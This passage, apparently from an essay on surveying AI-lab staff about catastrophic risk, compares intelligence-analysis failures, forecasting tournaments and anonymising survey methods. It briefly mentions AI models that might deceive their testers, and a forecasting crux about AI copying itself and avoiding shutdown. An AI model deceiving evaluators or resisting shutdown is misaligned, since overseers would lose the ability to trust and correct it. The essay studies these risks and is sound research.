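Three of these four agencies accepted the conclusion, but only two accepted the tubes as evidence and only one thought the other evidence was sufficient. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, criticised the phrase "most agencies believe" for hiding these differences. In its *Case Study*, it also complained that every agency had the same vote, whatever it knew about the subject.

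An average p(doom) can hide the same kind of conflict. Suppose everyone at a lab puts the risk at 10%, but half of them fear that AI systems will escape human control and dismiss the danger from terrorists, while the other half fear terrorists and think control is easy. Their answers would match even though they disagree about where the danger comes from, so a survey needs to collect reasons as well as probabilities.

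Giving specialists more weight helps only if you can tell which specialists to trust. The army's National Ground Intelligence Center, whose job included assessing conventional rockets, wrongly judged the tubes unsuitable for rockets. The Energy experts, who were right about the tubes, were still wrong about the programme.

### How a guess hardened

The WMD Commission thought it was reasonable for analysts to suspect Iraq, which had used chemical weapons before and had hidden a nuclear programme that surprised them in 1991. But the analysts let this hypothesis become a presumption. They began to demand proof that Iraq had no weapons and to treat contrary evidence as deception, so almost nothing could have proved them wrong. For example, Iraq's aluminium tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that it had declared to inspectors in 1996, but analysts called the rocket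 explanation a "cover story".

AI researchers could make the same mistake. Someone who counts a model's bad behaviour as a sign of danger, and its good behaviour as a sign that it is hiding something, will become more worried whatever happens. There are grounds for suspicion, since Iraq had hidden weapons work and a model might deceive its testers. Someone who treats every failure as a bug that the next version will fix will never become worried. ICD 203 tells analysts to identify developments that would change their judgement. A lab could ask employees to write down such developments before the next model's test results arrive.

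Much of the evidence also came from fewer sources than it seemed to. Virtually all the information on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Analysts often couldn't tell whether a series of CIA reports came from several people or just one. Allied governments shared reports without naming their sources, so agreement between the reports looked like independent confirmation. A lab has the same problem if twenty employees raise their risk estimates after reading the same incident report.

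The Senate Intelligence Committee found that analysts also based some judgements on earlier ones without carrying forward the uncertainty in those earlier judgements. Analysts took the presence of a certain kind of tanker truck as a sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. From that they inferred that Iraq might be moving chemical weapons, and largely from that inference they concluded that it had resumed making them. If each of these three steps had a 70% chance of being right, given that the earlier steps were right, there would be a 34% chance that all three were right.

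### Was it pressure or groupthink?

The Senate committee blamed a "collective presumption" that Iraq had weapons (quoted in CNN, 2004). Its members disagreed about whether analysts had also been under pressure to reach certain conclusions. The WMD Commission, which questioned the analysts closely, found no evidence that political pressure had changed any judgement. A CIA ombudsman had reached the same view after confidential interviews in 2003.

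These findings are good evidence against crude bullying, but weaker evidence against what FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) calls indirect politicization, in which leaders signal what they want to hear and reward those who comply. People who have convinced themselves of the answer their leaders want will sincerely deny that anyone influenced them. One Department of Energy analyst denied any political pressure but told the commission that the department "did not want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq wasn't rebuilding its programme. The commission also had no authority to investigate how policymakers had used the intelligence.

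It did find pressure from inside the agencies. Analysts at the CIA's centre for weapons of mass destruction said that managers rewarded judgements that fitted the consensus and discouraged others. In late 2003 one of them argued that Curveball was a fabricator, and his office director accused him of "making waves". Another wanted to publish a reassessment of Iraq's chemical weapons. According to the analysts, managers told both to leave the centre.

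The Carnegie Endowment (2005) argued that this episode contradicted the commission's finding that nobody had politicized the intelligence. But both analysts spoke up after the invasion, so their treatment can't explain what the agencies wrote in 2002. It does show that analysts could suffer for dissenting, and their colleagues presumably noticed.

In an April 2004 staff survey, 17% of the centre's analysts said that some managers with strong views made it hard to publish opposing ones, compared with 23% across the CIA's whole analysis directorate. The centre may have been no worse than the rest of the agency, but the survey may also have missed a problem there. People who share the consensus don't find out how hard it is to publish against it, and two who didn't share it had reportedly had to leave. A lab that asks its staff whether they feel free to disagree should also ask whether they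 have tried.

### Dissents, devil's advocates and rival teams

When agencies prepare a National Intelligence Estimate, each one comments on a draft and argues its case at a meeting. An agency that still disagrees can write a dissent into the text. The secret version of the estimate on Iraq included the State Department's objections, the Energy Department's view of the aluminum tubes, and the Air Force's doubts that Iraq was building drones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents.

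Recorded dissent can't help when everyone makes the same mistake, and no agency disputed in the key judgements that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. It also works less well for people lower in the hierarchy. Some analysts at the army's ground intelligence centre thought that the chemical stockpile was no more than 100 tons, but the DIA, which represented the centre, accepted the higher range. The commission rejected the analysts' complaint that someone had deliberately suppressed their view, because the centre had had several chances to record it.

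Dissents can also disappear when a report becomes public. The unclassified paper on Iraq, which came out days after the secret estimate, omitted the Air Force's dissent and the fact that the government's own nuclear experts doubted the centrifuge theory. It also turned opinions into statements of fact by dropping phrases such as "we judge". A lab would hide dissent from outsiders in a similar way if it published its staff's median p(doom) but kept the minority's reasons in an internal appendix.

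Other methods create disagreement on purpose. A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view whether or not she believes it. Competing teams separately analyse the same evidence and compare their conclusions. The agencies had both methods available in 2002, but the Senate committee found that they hadn't used them to question whether Iraq had active weapons programmes. The CIA did hire contractors to look at the tubes, but it gave them only its own information, and they finished in a day.

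Nobody knows how much these methods would have helped. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) found that the agencies increasingly used such formal techniques without systematically evaluating them. Experiments give some support to devil's advocacy but not to the analysis of competing hypotheses, a popular technique in which analysts check each piece of evidence against every possible explanation.

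A devil's advocate may have little effect if colleagues know she is only playing a part. A lab with people who sincerely disagree could give them the time and documents to make their case. A lab could also test devil's advocacy by showing a random half of its staff the strongest argument against the majority view before they answer, then comparing their estimates with those of the other half.

### How accurate are analysts?

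The Iraq case is famous because the analysts were wrong, so it is weak evidence of how often analysts are right. Mandel and Irwin (2021) note in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations don't track the accuracy of their forecasts. Canada is an exception. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from intelligence reports. The forecasts came from two teams in a secretariat that briefs Canadian leaders on the Middle East and Africa (Yirka 2014, *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*). Barnes used to work at the secretariat.

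The forecasts were very well calibrated. They also discriminated well, meaning they gave higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, with probabilities too close to 50%. A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found the same pattern in the 2,013 forecasts whose phrases the researchers could translate into numbers.

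Good scores are less impressive if the questions are easy. A Policy Options article about the study gives two sample forecasts: that two countries were very unlikely to decide on an offensive war within six months, and that distrust was almost certain to stop two parties from forming a stronger alliance. Both predict little change, which is often correct. The follow-up found no evidence that easy topics explained most of the analysts' success, since the analysts did as well on their key judgements as on the rest. But Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, worried that these results might not be comparable with earlier research in which experts had done worse.

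If lab employees share the Canadians' habit of hedging towards 50%, someone whose evidence supports a 2% risk of catastrophe might say 10%. But lowering every employee's estimate on that basis would be rash, because the Canadian analysts forecast kinds of events that they or their colleagues had seen many times, and the researchers could check the outcomes.

The US agencies have also compared their reports with an internal prediction market, and the market was more accurate. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) took 99 forecasts from 41 reports and compared them with the market's forecasts on the same questions. The reports expressed likelihoods in words, so experienced analysts who hadn't taken part in the market read them and assigned the probabilities.

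Mandel (2019) disputed that conclusion in *Too soon to tell*. The five analysts had given their own forecasts before they judged what the reports implied, so their opinions could have influenced their reading. Kent's board read anything from 20% to 80% into a phrase it had approved, so five analysts could easily misread phrases that somebody else had written. Some of the error that the study attributed to the reports may therefore have come from the analysts' reading of them. As *Too soon to tell* also points out, the market ran on a classified network. Its traders therefore worked for the government too, so the study did not compare insiders with outsiders.

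### What a lab could borrow

A lab could easily adopt numerical probabilities and publish minority views. The minority's reasons should appear in the same document as the headline figure, and individual employees should be able to submit them without going through a manager. ICD 203 requires analysts to tell their readers about significant disagreements between agencies. A lab could commit to doing the same for disagreements between its safety staff and its executives.

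The directive also provides for an ombudsman who can counsel analysts, arbitrate disputes and open inquiries into bias or political influence. Analysts normally have to complain within their own agency first, but they can go straight to the ombudsman if they think their agency won't keep the complaint confidential. The ombudsman holds no other position in the office, to stay neutral. An ombudsman at a lab could check how managers word, follow up and summarise surveys. Such a check might have caught the faults in Anthropic's 2026 survey before publication.

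But an ombudsman can do little when the pressure comes from the person at the top. Both the standards and the ombudsman were in place in May 2025, when Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, fired the acting head of the council that produces National Intelligence Estimates and his deputy. According to Just Security, the firings came within days of the release of an assessment that was awkward for the administration. Gabbard's deputy chief of staff said the two officials had themselves been "politicizing intelligence."

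The State Department's analysts could contradict the CIA in 2002 partly because they didn't work for it. Every team at a lab ultimately answers to the same chief executive, so the nearest equivalent is an outside body with access to the lab's models and documents, such as METR. That body would need the right to publish its disagreement. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, Anthropic could have vetoed the publication of any disagreement.

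Intelligence analysts also don't own stock whose value depends on their conclusions. The analysts who misjudged Iraq's weapons had careers to protect but no such stock, and they still went badly wrong. A lab therefore could not expect unbiased estimates just from removing employees' financial stake in the answer. It can at least ensure that the person who polices the process has no such stake, by hiring an ombudsman from outside and paying them a fixed salary with no shares.

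## What do forecasting tournaments show about experts and outsiders?

Researchers measured how accurate Canada's intelligence analysts were by scoring their reports afterwards. In a forecasting tournament, the organisers plan the scoring before anyone makes a forecast, so they can compare specialists with outsiders on the same questions. In 2022, the organisers of one tournament asked both groups how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

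### How a tournament works

The organisers write questions precise enough that nobody can dispute the answer afterwards. "Will tension rise in the South China Sea?" is too vague, but "Will two countries' navies exchange fire there before 1 June, according to Reuters?" would do. Forecasters each give a probability and can change it whenever news arrives. After the deadline, the organisers score each day's forecast, average the scores over the time the question was open and tell forecasters how they did.

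Suppose a question is open for 100 days and the event happens. One forecaster says 30% for the first 60 days, then sees some news and says 80% for the other 40. Her average Brier score is 0.6 × 0.49 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.31. A colleague who stays at 30% scores 0.49, which is worse.

The best-known winner of a forecasting tournament is the Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led. It recruited thousands of online volunteers to answer geopolitical questions from IARPA, an agency that funds research for US intelligence. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes the volunteers as mostly American men, with an average age of forty.

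The project also ran experiments on its volunteers. A randomly chosen group took a short course in probability and common biases, which improved their accuracy by around 10%. People who worked in teams did better than people who worked alone. Each year the project put the most accurate 2%, whom it called superforecasters, in teams together for the next year. Most stayed well above average, which would not have happened if they had only been lucky, so skill at these questions seems to last. For its official forecasts, the project combined the volunteers' answers and moved the result further from 50%, a step called extremizing.

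Most of the questions resolved within about a year, and IARPA tended to choose questions about events that seemed between 10% and 90% likely. Superforecasters therefore earned their reputation by forecasting near-term events that seemed neither very unlikely nor almost certain.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Extinction is much harder to fit into this format. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that good short-term stand-ins for the long-run outcome are elusive. Later that year the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a research group that Tetlock helped to found, tried anyway. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 people. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, disease or other large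 risks. It had four stages:

1. Everyone forecast alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts.
3. FRI merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other.
4. Teams read other teams' summaries of the arguments, and everyone settled on a final forecast.

FRI gave prizes for accuracy and for good written reasoning. For questions that would take decades to resolve, it scored people on how well they predicted one another's forecasts (reciprocal scoring). Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives the final medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

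| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Human population falls below 5,000 | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Human population falls below 5,000 | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

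The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Their estimate for extinction by 2030 was 200 times as high, although both groups thought extinction that soon was very unlikely.

The two groups disagreed partly about whether an AI could kill everyone even if it tried. Sceptics wrote that killing everyone would be extremely hard logistically and that an AI would gain little by hunting down people in remote places. Others answered that an AI might invent weapons nobody has thought of, and would need to succeed only once.

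Different expectations about how soon powerful AI will arrive explain only part of the gap between superforecasters and experts. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply exists by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high.

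People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease. Knowing a lot about AI is no reason to be more afraid of nuclear war, so some of the disagreement probably comes from general differences in how people judge disasters.

The tournament's AI experts were not a sample of lab staff, and they may not have been typical of AI experts either. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of superforecasters. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed through months of work may have been unusually interested in existential risk.

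### Why months of argument changed so little

FRI paid participants to be persuasive, but hardly anyone changed their mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially. They think it more likely that people looked for support for what they already believed, and did so more freely when they wouldn't soon be embarrassed by a wrong forecast. Consistent with this, the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk.

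The second finding suggests a bias. The first is weaker evidence of one, because someone who thinks the danger starts only when AI far surpasses people, perhaps in 2045, would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

Perhaps participants didn't argue much. One recalled that a single early forecast took about 90 minutes, that the dozen teammates were mostly anonymous usernames, and that replies often took more than a week, by which time this participant had forgotten the original reasoning. Another repeatedly wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in depth.

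FRI's next study gave participants a much better chance to talk. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The worried participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in effective altruism. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Both groups read background material, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median worried participant spent 31.

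According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (March 2024), the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants didn't attribute even these small changes to the discussion. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of their disagreement.

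### What the two sides disagreed about

The sceptics and the worried group both gave around a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They also gave similar chances that AI would do severe harm over the next thousand years, such as a major fall in population or wellbeing, with the sceptics at 30% and the worried group at 40%. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

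The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from what happened to large mammals when a cleverer species arrived. The two groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to warnings. The worried group put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. A commenter on the study thought this was hard to avoid, because anyone predicting a break with history has to explain why it would happen, while a sceptic can just point out that it never has.

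Participants also looked for cruxes, events by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was METR or a similar group finding that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. FRI expected one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

A made-up example shows why one event does so little to narrow the disagreement. A worried expert puts the risk at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 0.12%, a gap of 19.9 points. The expert gives METR a 50% chance of finding these abilities, and would move to 25% if it did and 15% if it didn't. The sceptic gives the finding a 10% chance, and would move to 0.6% if it happened and 0.07% if it didn't. If METR finds the abilities, the sceptic's estimate rises fivefold, but the gap widens to 24.4 points. If it doesn't, the gap narrows only to 14.9 points.

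A lab that hopes to settle disagreements among its staff by getting them to talk could learn a lot about where they differ, but it shouldn't expect them to agree on an estimate, and should be a little suspicious if they do.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened.

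| AI result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four rows, but every row reflects the same surprise, which was that language models improved faster than expected. If the rows count as one result, the average row favours the experts by only about 2.5 to 1. Multiplying the ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the four results were independent.

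Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, but there their forecasts were less accurate. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Both groups greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, the experts by more. These were mostly different experts from those who forecast AI, but the pattern suggests that specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field. That tendency would have made their AI forecasts more accurate in these years whether or not they had special knowledge.

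Across all the questions, experts working in their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and members of the public did far worse than both groups. Individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

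FRI had hoped to use the short-run scores to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and people's estimates of the long-term risks were all close to zero. Many of the 38 short-run questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly, so they didn't separate strong forecasters from weak ones very well. It would still be wrong to say that the better forecasters in this tournament were either more or less worried about extinction than the others.

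### The panel's forecasts in 2026

FRI also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about once a month since 2025. Its first working paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), covers 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry. Because the panel repeats some questions, it can show whether people change their minds.

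Experts and superforecasters have both raised their forecasts of AI's impact, and superforecasters have raised theirs more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports how panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, first in 2025 and again in spring 2026. The experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. The superforecasters' median date for artificial general intelligence, if it comes this century, was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. Forecasters who underestimated the pace of AI progress in 2022 seem to have adjusted their views.

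In May and June 2026, the LEAP panel forecast the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the experts' median forecasts were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 12% by 2100. LEAP's experts include economists and many others who would never have joined a tournament about extinction, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

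The forecasts depended heavily on how fast AI improves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the experts' median by 2100 was 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Superforecasters still thought serious harm from AI was likely. Their median chance of an AI event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage was 70%, compared with 62% for the experts.

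LEAP doesn't appear to have published separate figures for employees of frontier labs. The closest evidence is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which found no systematic differences between people in industry, computer scientists, economists and policy staff. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had 57 industry professionals among its 277 experts. If working in industry strongly distorted people's forecasts, or greatly improved them, the group might have stood out. But those early questions were about AI's progress and uses, not catastrophe, and "industry" includes people who don't work at frontier labs.

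The panel has also had trouble with wording. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises a question that asked what share of panelists would later choose each of three scenarios (slow, moderate and rapid progress). People read the results as the chance of each scenario, which can differ from the share who would choose it. If rapid progress has a 10% chance, and 70% of panelists would choose "rapid" if it came but 15% would choose it even if it didn't, the expected share choosing "rapid" is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 15%, or about 21%. FRI corrected its description of the question but maintained that its main findings stood.

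### Did insiders see it coming?

People who trust the labs' warnings often argue that insiders expected rapid AI progress when outsiders dismissed it. The 2022 tournament gives this some support, since AI experts were less wrong than superforecasters on all four AI questions. But the experts were still wrong, and gave the Olympiad result less than a one in ten chance.

LEAP's experts were also too cautious. In 2025 they gave AI a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved using AI in November 2026.

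None of these experts were chosen for working at a lab, and the labs' own leaders have tended to err in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent predictions. By September it had settled five, and only one, the Olympiad gold medal, had come true. The failures included Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, and a forecast that comes true a year late counts as a miss, just as if it had never come true. Still, it's hard to find a record of resolved forecasts in which lab insiders were more accurate than everyone else.

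Even a record like that would show only that insiders know how fast AI is improving, not that they know what will happen once powerful AI arrives. Superforecasters' and experts' estimates of extinction risk differed sixfold even when FRI told them to assume that powerful AI would arrive.

### Better records and no shares

In the one tournament that asked about AI alongside long-term risks, superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts overall and clearly worse on AI. The argument for listening to superforecasters instead is that they have proven records and no financial stake in the answer, but they earned those records on other subjects.

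Superforecasters are famously said to have been 30% better than intelligence analysts who had access to secrets, but much of that gap could have come from how the forecasts were combined rather than who made them. The comparison was between the Good Judgment Project's cleverly combined forecasts and the prices in an internal play-money market with few traders. Such thin markets tend to do worse than well-combined forecasts. The claim is therefore not strong evidence that good judgement is worth more than inside information.

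Superforecasters don't usually own shares in Anthropic, which is an advantage given what happened to the mortgage managers. Another commenter on the 2023 collaboration added that believers in AI risk have more than money at stake, because if they are right, they may be among the most important people in history. But superforecasters also have an identity to protect. They made their name by resisting dramatic stories, and many of them know each other. In 2022 they were better than experts at predicting superforecasters' views, but no better at predicting experts' views.

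Good forecasters also disagree about AI risk. Comments on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* discuss Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record whose estimates of AI risk are far higher than those of the tournament's superforecasters. Anyone who wants to follow the best forecasters therefore has to decide which ones to follow.

### Why skill at one-year questions may not carry over

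Most things don't change much in a year. A forecaster who has learned this will do well in tournaments, and so will a rule that always predicts no change. That rule would also put the probability of human extinction at zero, and it would score perfectly on that question unless extinction happened. Expecting little change, which helps forecasters on ordinary questions, could therefore make them worse at estimating extinction risk, or it could help them there as well, since most predictions of the end of the world have been wrong.

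We can't easily learn which from tournaments, because they rarely test very small probabilities. To find out whether someone's 0.38% should be 3%, you would need many questions about unlikely events. Suppose a forecaster gave 0.38% to each of 100 unrelated events. If she is right, there is about a 68% chance that none of them happens. If the true figure is 3%, about three should happen, and the chance of none is only 5%. A hundred such questions would be a decent test, but IARPA mostly avoided them.

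AI forecasters raise the same problem. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they equal or beat the best people on ordinary tournament questions, and that the next step is to learn how their performance declines on other kinds of questions. In September, FRI asked four leading models for the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity by 2050. Their answers ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, with a median of 6%, three times the human experts' figure. The models own no shares in AI labs, but they learned from what people had written about AI risk, so their forecasts aren't really independent of human opinion.

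A lab could test whether its staff forecast AI better than outsiders do. It could give LEAP's questions to a random sample of employees, with the same wording and at the same time as LEAP's panel, and score both groups as the outcomes become known. If employees beat the panel at predicting what next year's models can do, but not how much harm they cause, that would be a reason to trust them more about capabilities than about safety.

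## How can employees answer honestly when they fear exposure and no outcome can be scored?

A lab can't score its employees' estimates of extinction risk the way it can score their forecasts of next year's models, so an employee gains nothing by estimating that risk carefully and honestly. She may also lose something if a manager, a journalist or a lawyer learns what she said. Survey researchers treat these as separate problems, with some methods that hide each person's answer and others that reward honesty when nobody can check the answers.

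### Removing names isn't enough

Suppose a lab of 5,300 people leaves names off its survey but asks for each person's team, length of service and level. With 60 teams, four bands of service and four levels, there are 960 combinations, with an average of fewer than six people in each. Some combinations will cover dozens of people, but others will cover only one, and anyone with the answers and a staff directory could look up what that person said. Written reasons are even riskier, because an employee who explains her 40% estimate by describing an incident that only six people know about has nearly identified herself.

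An outside host, such as a university or a survey firm, can keep the raw answers away from the lab and send back only summary tables. The host needs to know who has replied so that it can remind the others, but it can store that list separately from the answers. If employees also choose private codes, the host can match their answers from year to year without their names. Staff should reply from their own phones, because a company laptop may record what they type. A court could still order the host to hand over its records, so the host should delete any that link people to answers as soon as it no longer needs them.

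The host should also withhold results for small groups, such as those with fewer than ten people. This rule, called a minimum cell size, can fail when tables overlap. Suppose one table shows that a team of 11 gave an average answer of 12%, and another shows that the ten members who joined in the past three years gave an average of 8%. Both groups are large enough to publish, but anyone can calculate that the remaining member answered 52%, because 11 × 12 − 10 × 8 = 52. The host therefore has to check all the tables together, and merge or drop groups until nobody's answer can be worked out by subtraction.

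Minimum cell sizes can also hide the answers that outsiders most want. If only eight people have investigated a serious incident, the host can't publish their average, and averaging their answers with those of 40 colleagues who know nothing about it will obscure what they learned.

### Hiding the answer in a coin toss

None of this works unless employees trust the host. Warner's *Randomized Response* (1965) proposed a method that protects people even from whoever collects their answers, using a spinner that only the respondent can see. Utrecht University's *Randomized Response* describes a version in which dice, cards or coins determine which of two statements a person answers.

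A lab employee could toss two coins at home. If both land heads, which happens a quarter of the time, she says whether "I put the risk at 10% or below" is true. Otherwise, she says whether "I put the risk above 10%" is true. She reports only "true" or "false", so nobody else knows which statement she answered.

The lab can still work out the share of staff who put the risk above 10%. Call that share π. These employees say "true" 75% of the time and everyone else says it 25% of the time, so:

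share saying "true" = 0.75π + 0.25(1 − π) = 0.25 + 0.50π

If 40% say "true", π is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.50 = 30%.

The coins add noise. With 400 respondents, the standard error is about 4.9 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. The lab would need more than 1,800 respondents to bring that down to 2.3. A more even gamble would protect people better but add more noise, as the table shows for a lab where the true share is 30%.

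| Chance of answering the direct statement | Standard error with 400 people | Chance that someone who says "true" puts the risk above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (ordinary question) | 2.3 points | 100% |
| 90% | 3.0 points | 79% |
| 75% | 4.9 points | 56% |
| 60% | 12.5 points | 39% |
| 50% | No estimate possible | 30% |

With two coins, a manager who sees "true" next to somebody's name should raise his suspicion from 30% to 56%. That gives the employee deniability, but not complete secrecy. Warner pointed out that researchers can estimate a whole distribution by asking about several ranges. A lab could also ask about 1% and 50%, with new tosses for each question, but each extra answer would reveal a little more about the person.

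Randomised response adds noise, so it is worth using only if enough people would lie when asked directly. If 30% of employees are worried and a third of them would deny it, a direct survey would report about 20%, however many people it asked. With 400 respondents, randomised response has a smaller typical error than a direct survey if more than about one in seven worried employees would lie. With 1,600 respondents, the threshold falls to about one in fourteen, because a larger sample reduces noise but not bias.

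These comparisons assume that everyone follows the instructions. If a fifth of staff ignored the coins and said "untrue" to be safe, 32% would say "true" and the estimate would fall from 30% to 14%. If that fifth answered at random instead, the estimate would rise to 34%. A lab could check for this by using the same coin method on a question whose answer it already knows, such as what share of its staff work in London.

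Some versions of randomized response don't need coins. DRZE's *Randomized response*, from a German bioethics centre, describes a doping survey in which people whose mothers were born between January and April answered "yes" whatever the truth. The researchers knew how common such birthdays are but not whose mothers had them. This design makes only a "yes" deniable, because a mother's birthday can't explain a "no". If "yes" meant a high p(doom), the design would suit a team where only a high estimate is awkward to admit, but not a safety team where a low one is.

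### List experiments

In a list experiment, people say how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. A random half of staff see four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle". The other half see the same four plus "I put the risk above 10%". If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, about 30% of staff put the risk above 10%.

The list method is easier to explain than coin tosses but usually noisier. With 200 people in each half and a standard deviation of one statement, the standard error is about 10 points, twice that of the two-coin method. An employee for whom all five statements are true also reveals her answer to the sensitive one, so the list should include something that is true of few people. Colleagues who compare lists will quickly find out which statement is the sensitive one.

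Researchers can test these methods only when they know the true answers from another source, and the results conflict. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016) asked people in Mississippi how they had voted in a 2011 referendum on abortion, then compared the answers with the official result. Direct questions understated the vote against the measure, while a list experiment and randomised response both came closer to the actual figure. Höglinger and Jann (2018) ran online dice games in which they could tell who had cheated. Several forms of randomised response did no better than a direct question at getting cheats to admit it, and one form wrongly classified some honest players as cheats.

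Lab staff may be better than most people at following the instructions and seeing why the coins protect them. But there is no official count of their beliefs to check the results against, so the best a lab can do is ask a random half of its staff directly and the other half with coins. If the estimated share above 10% were much higher in the coin group, and the London question came out right, fear would be the likely reason for the difference.

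### The Bayesian truth serum

Hiding people's answers makes honesty safer but doesn't give them a reason to take the question seriously. A proper scoring rule would, but it requires an outcome to score. In 2004, MIT professor Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which scores each answer using only other people's answers.

Each employee answers a multiple-choice question, such as whether the risk is above 10%, and predicts what percentage of her colleagues will choose each answer. If she chooses answer k, her score is:

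ln(xₖ / ȳₖ) + Σ xⱼ ln(yⱼ / xⱼ)

Here xₖ is the share of staff who chose answer k, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The first term is positive when her answer is more common than people predicted. The sum over all answers scores her own predictions, yⱼ, and is zero if they are exactly right and negative otherwise.

Paying for surprisingly common answers encourages honesty because people treat their own opinion as a clue about everyone else's. A worried employee tends to think worry is more common than her calmer colleagues do, so she expects them to underestimate it.

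For example, suppose everyone starts out thinking that the share of staff who put the risk above 10% is either 60% or 20%, with equal probability. An employee who puts it above 10% now thinks the 60% case is three times as likely as the 20% case, and predicts that 50% of staff will say "above". An employee who puts it at 10% or less predicts that 33% will. If everybody else answers honestly, the first part of the score is as follows.

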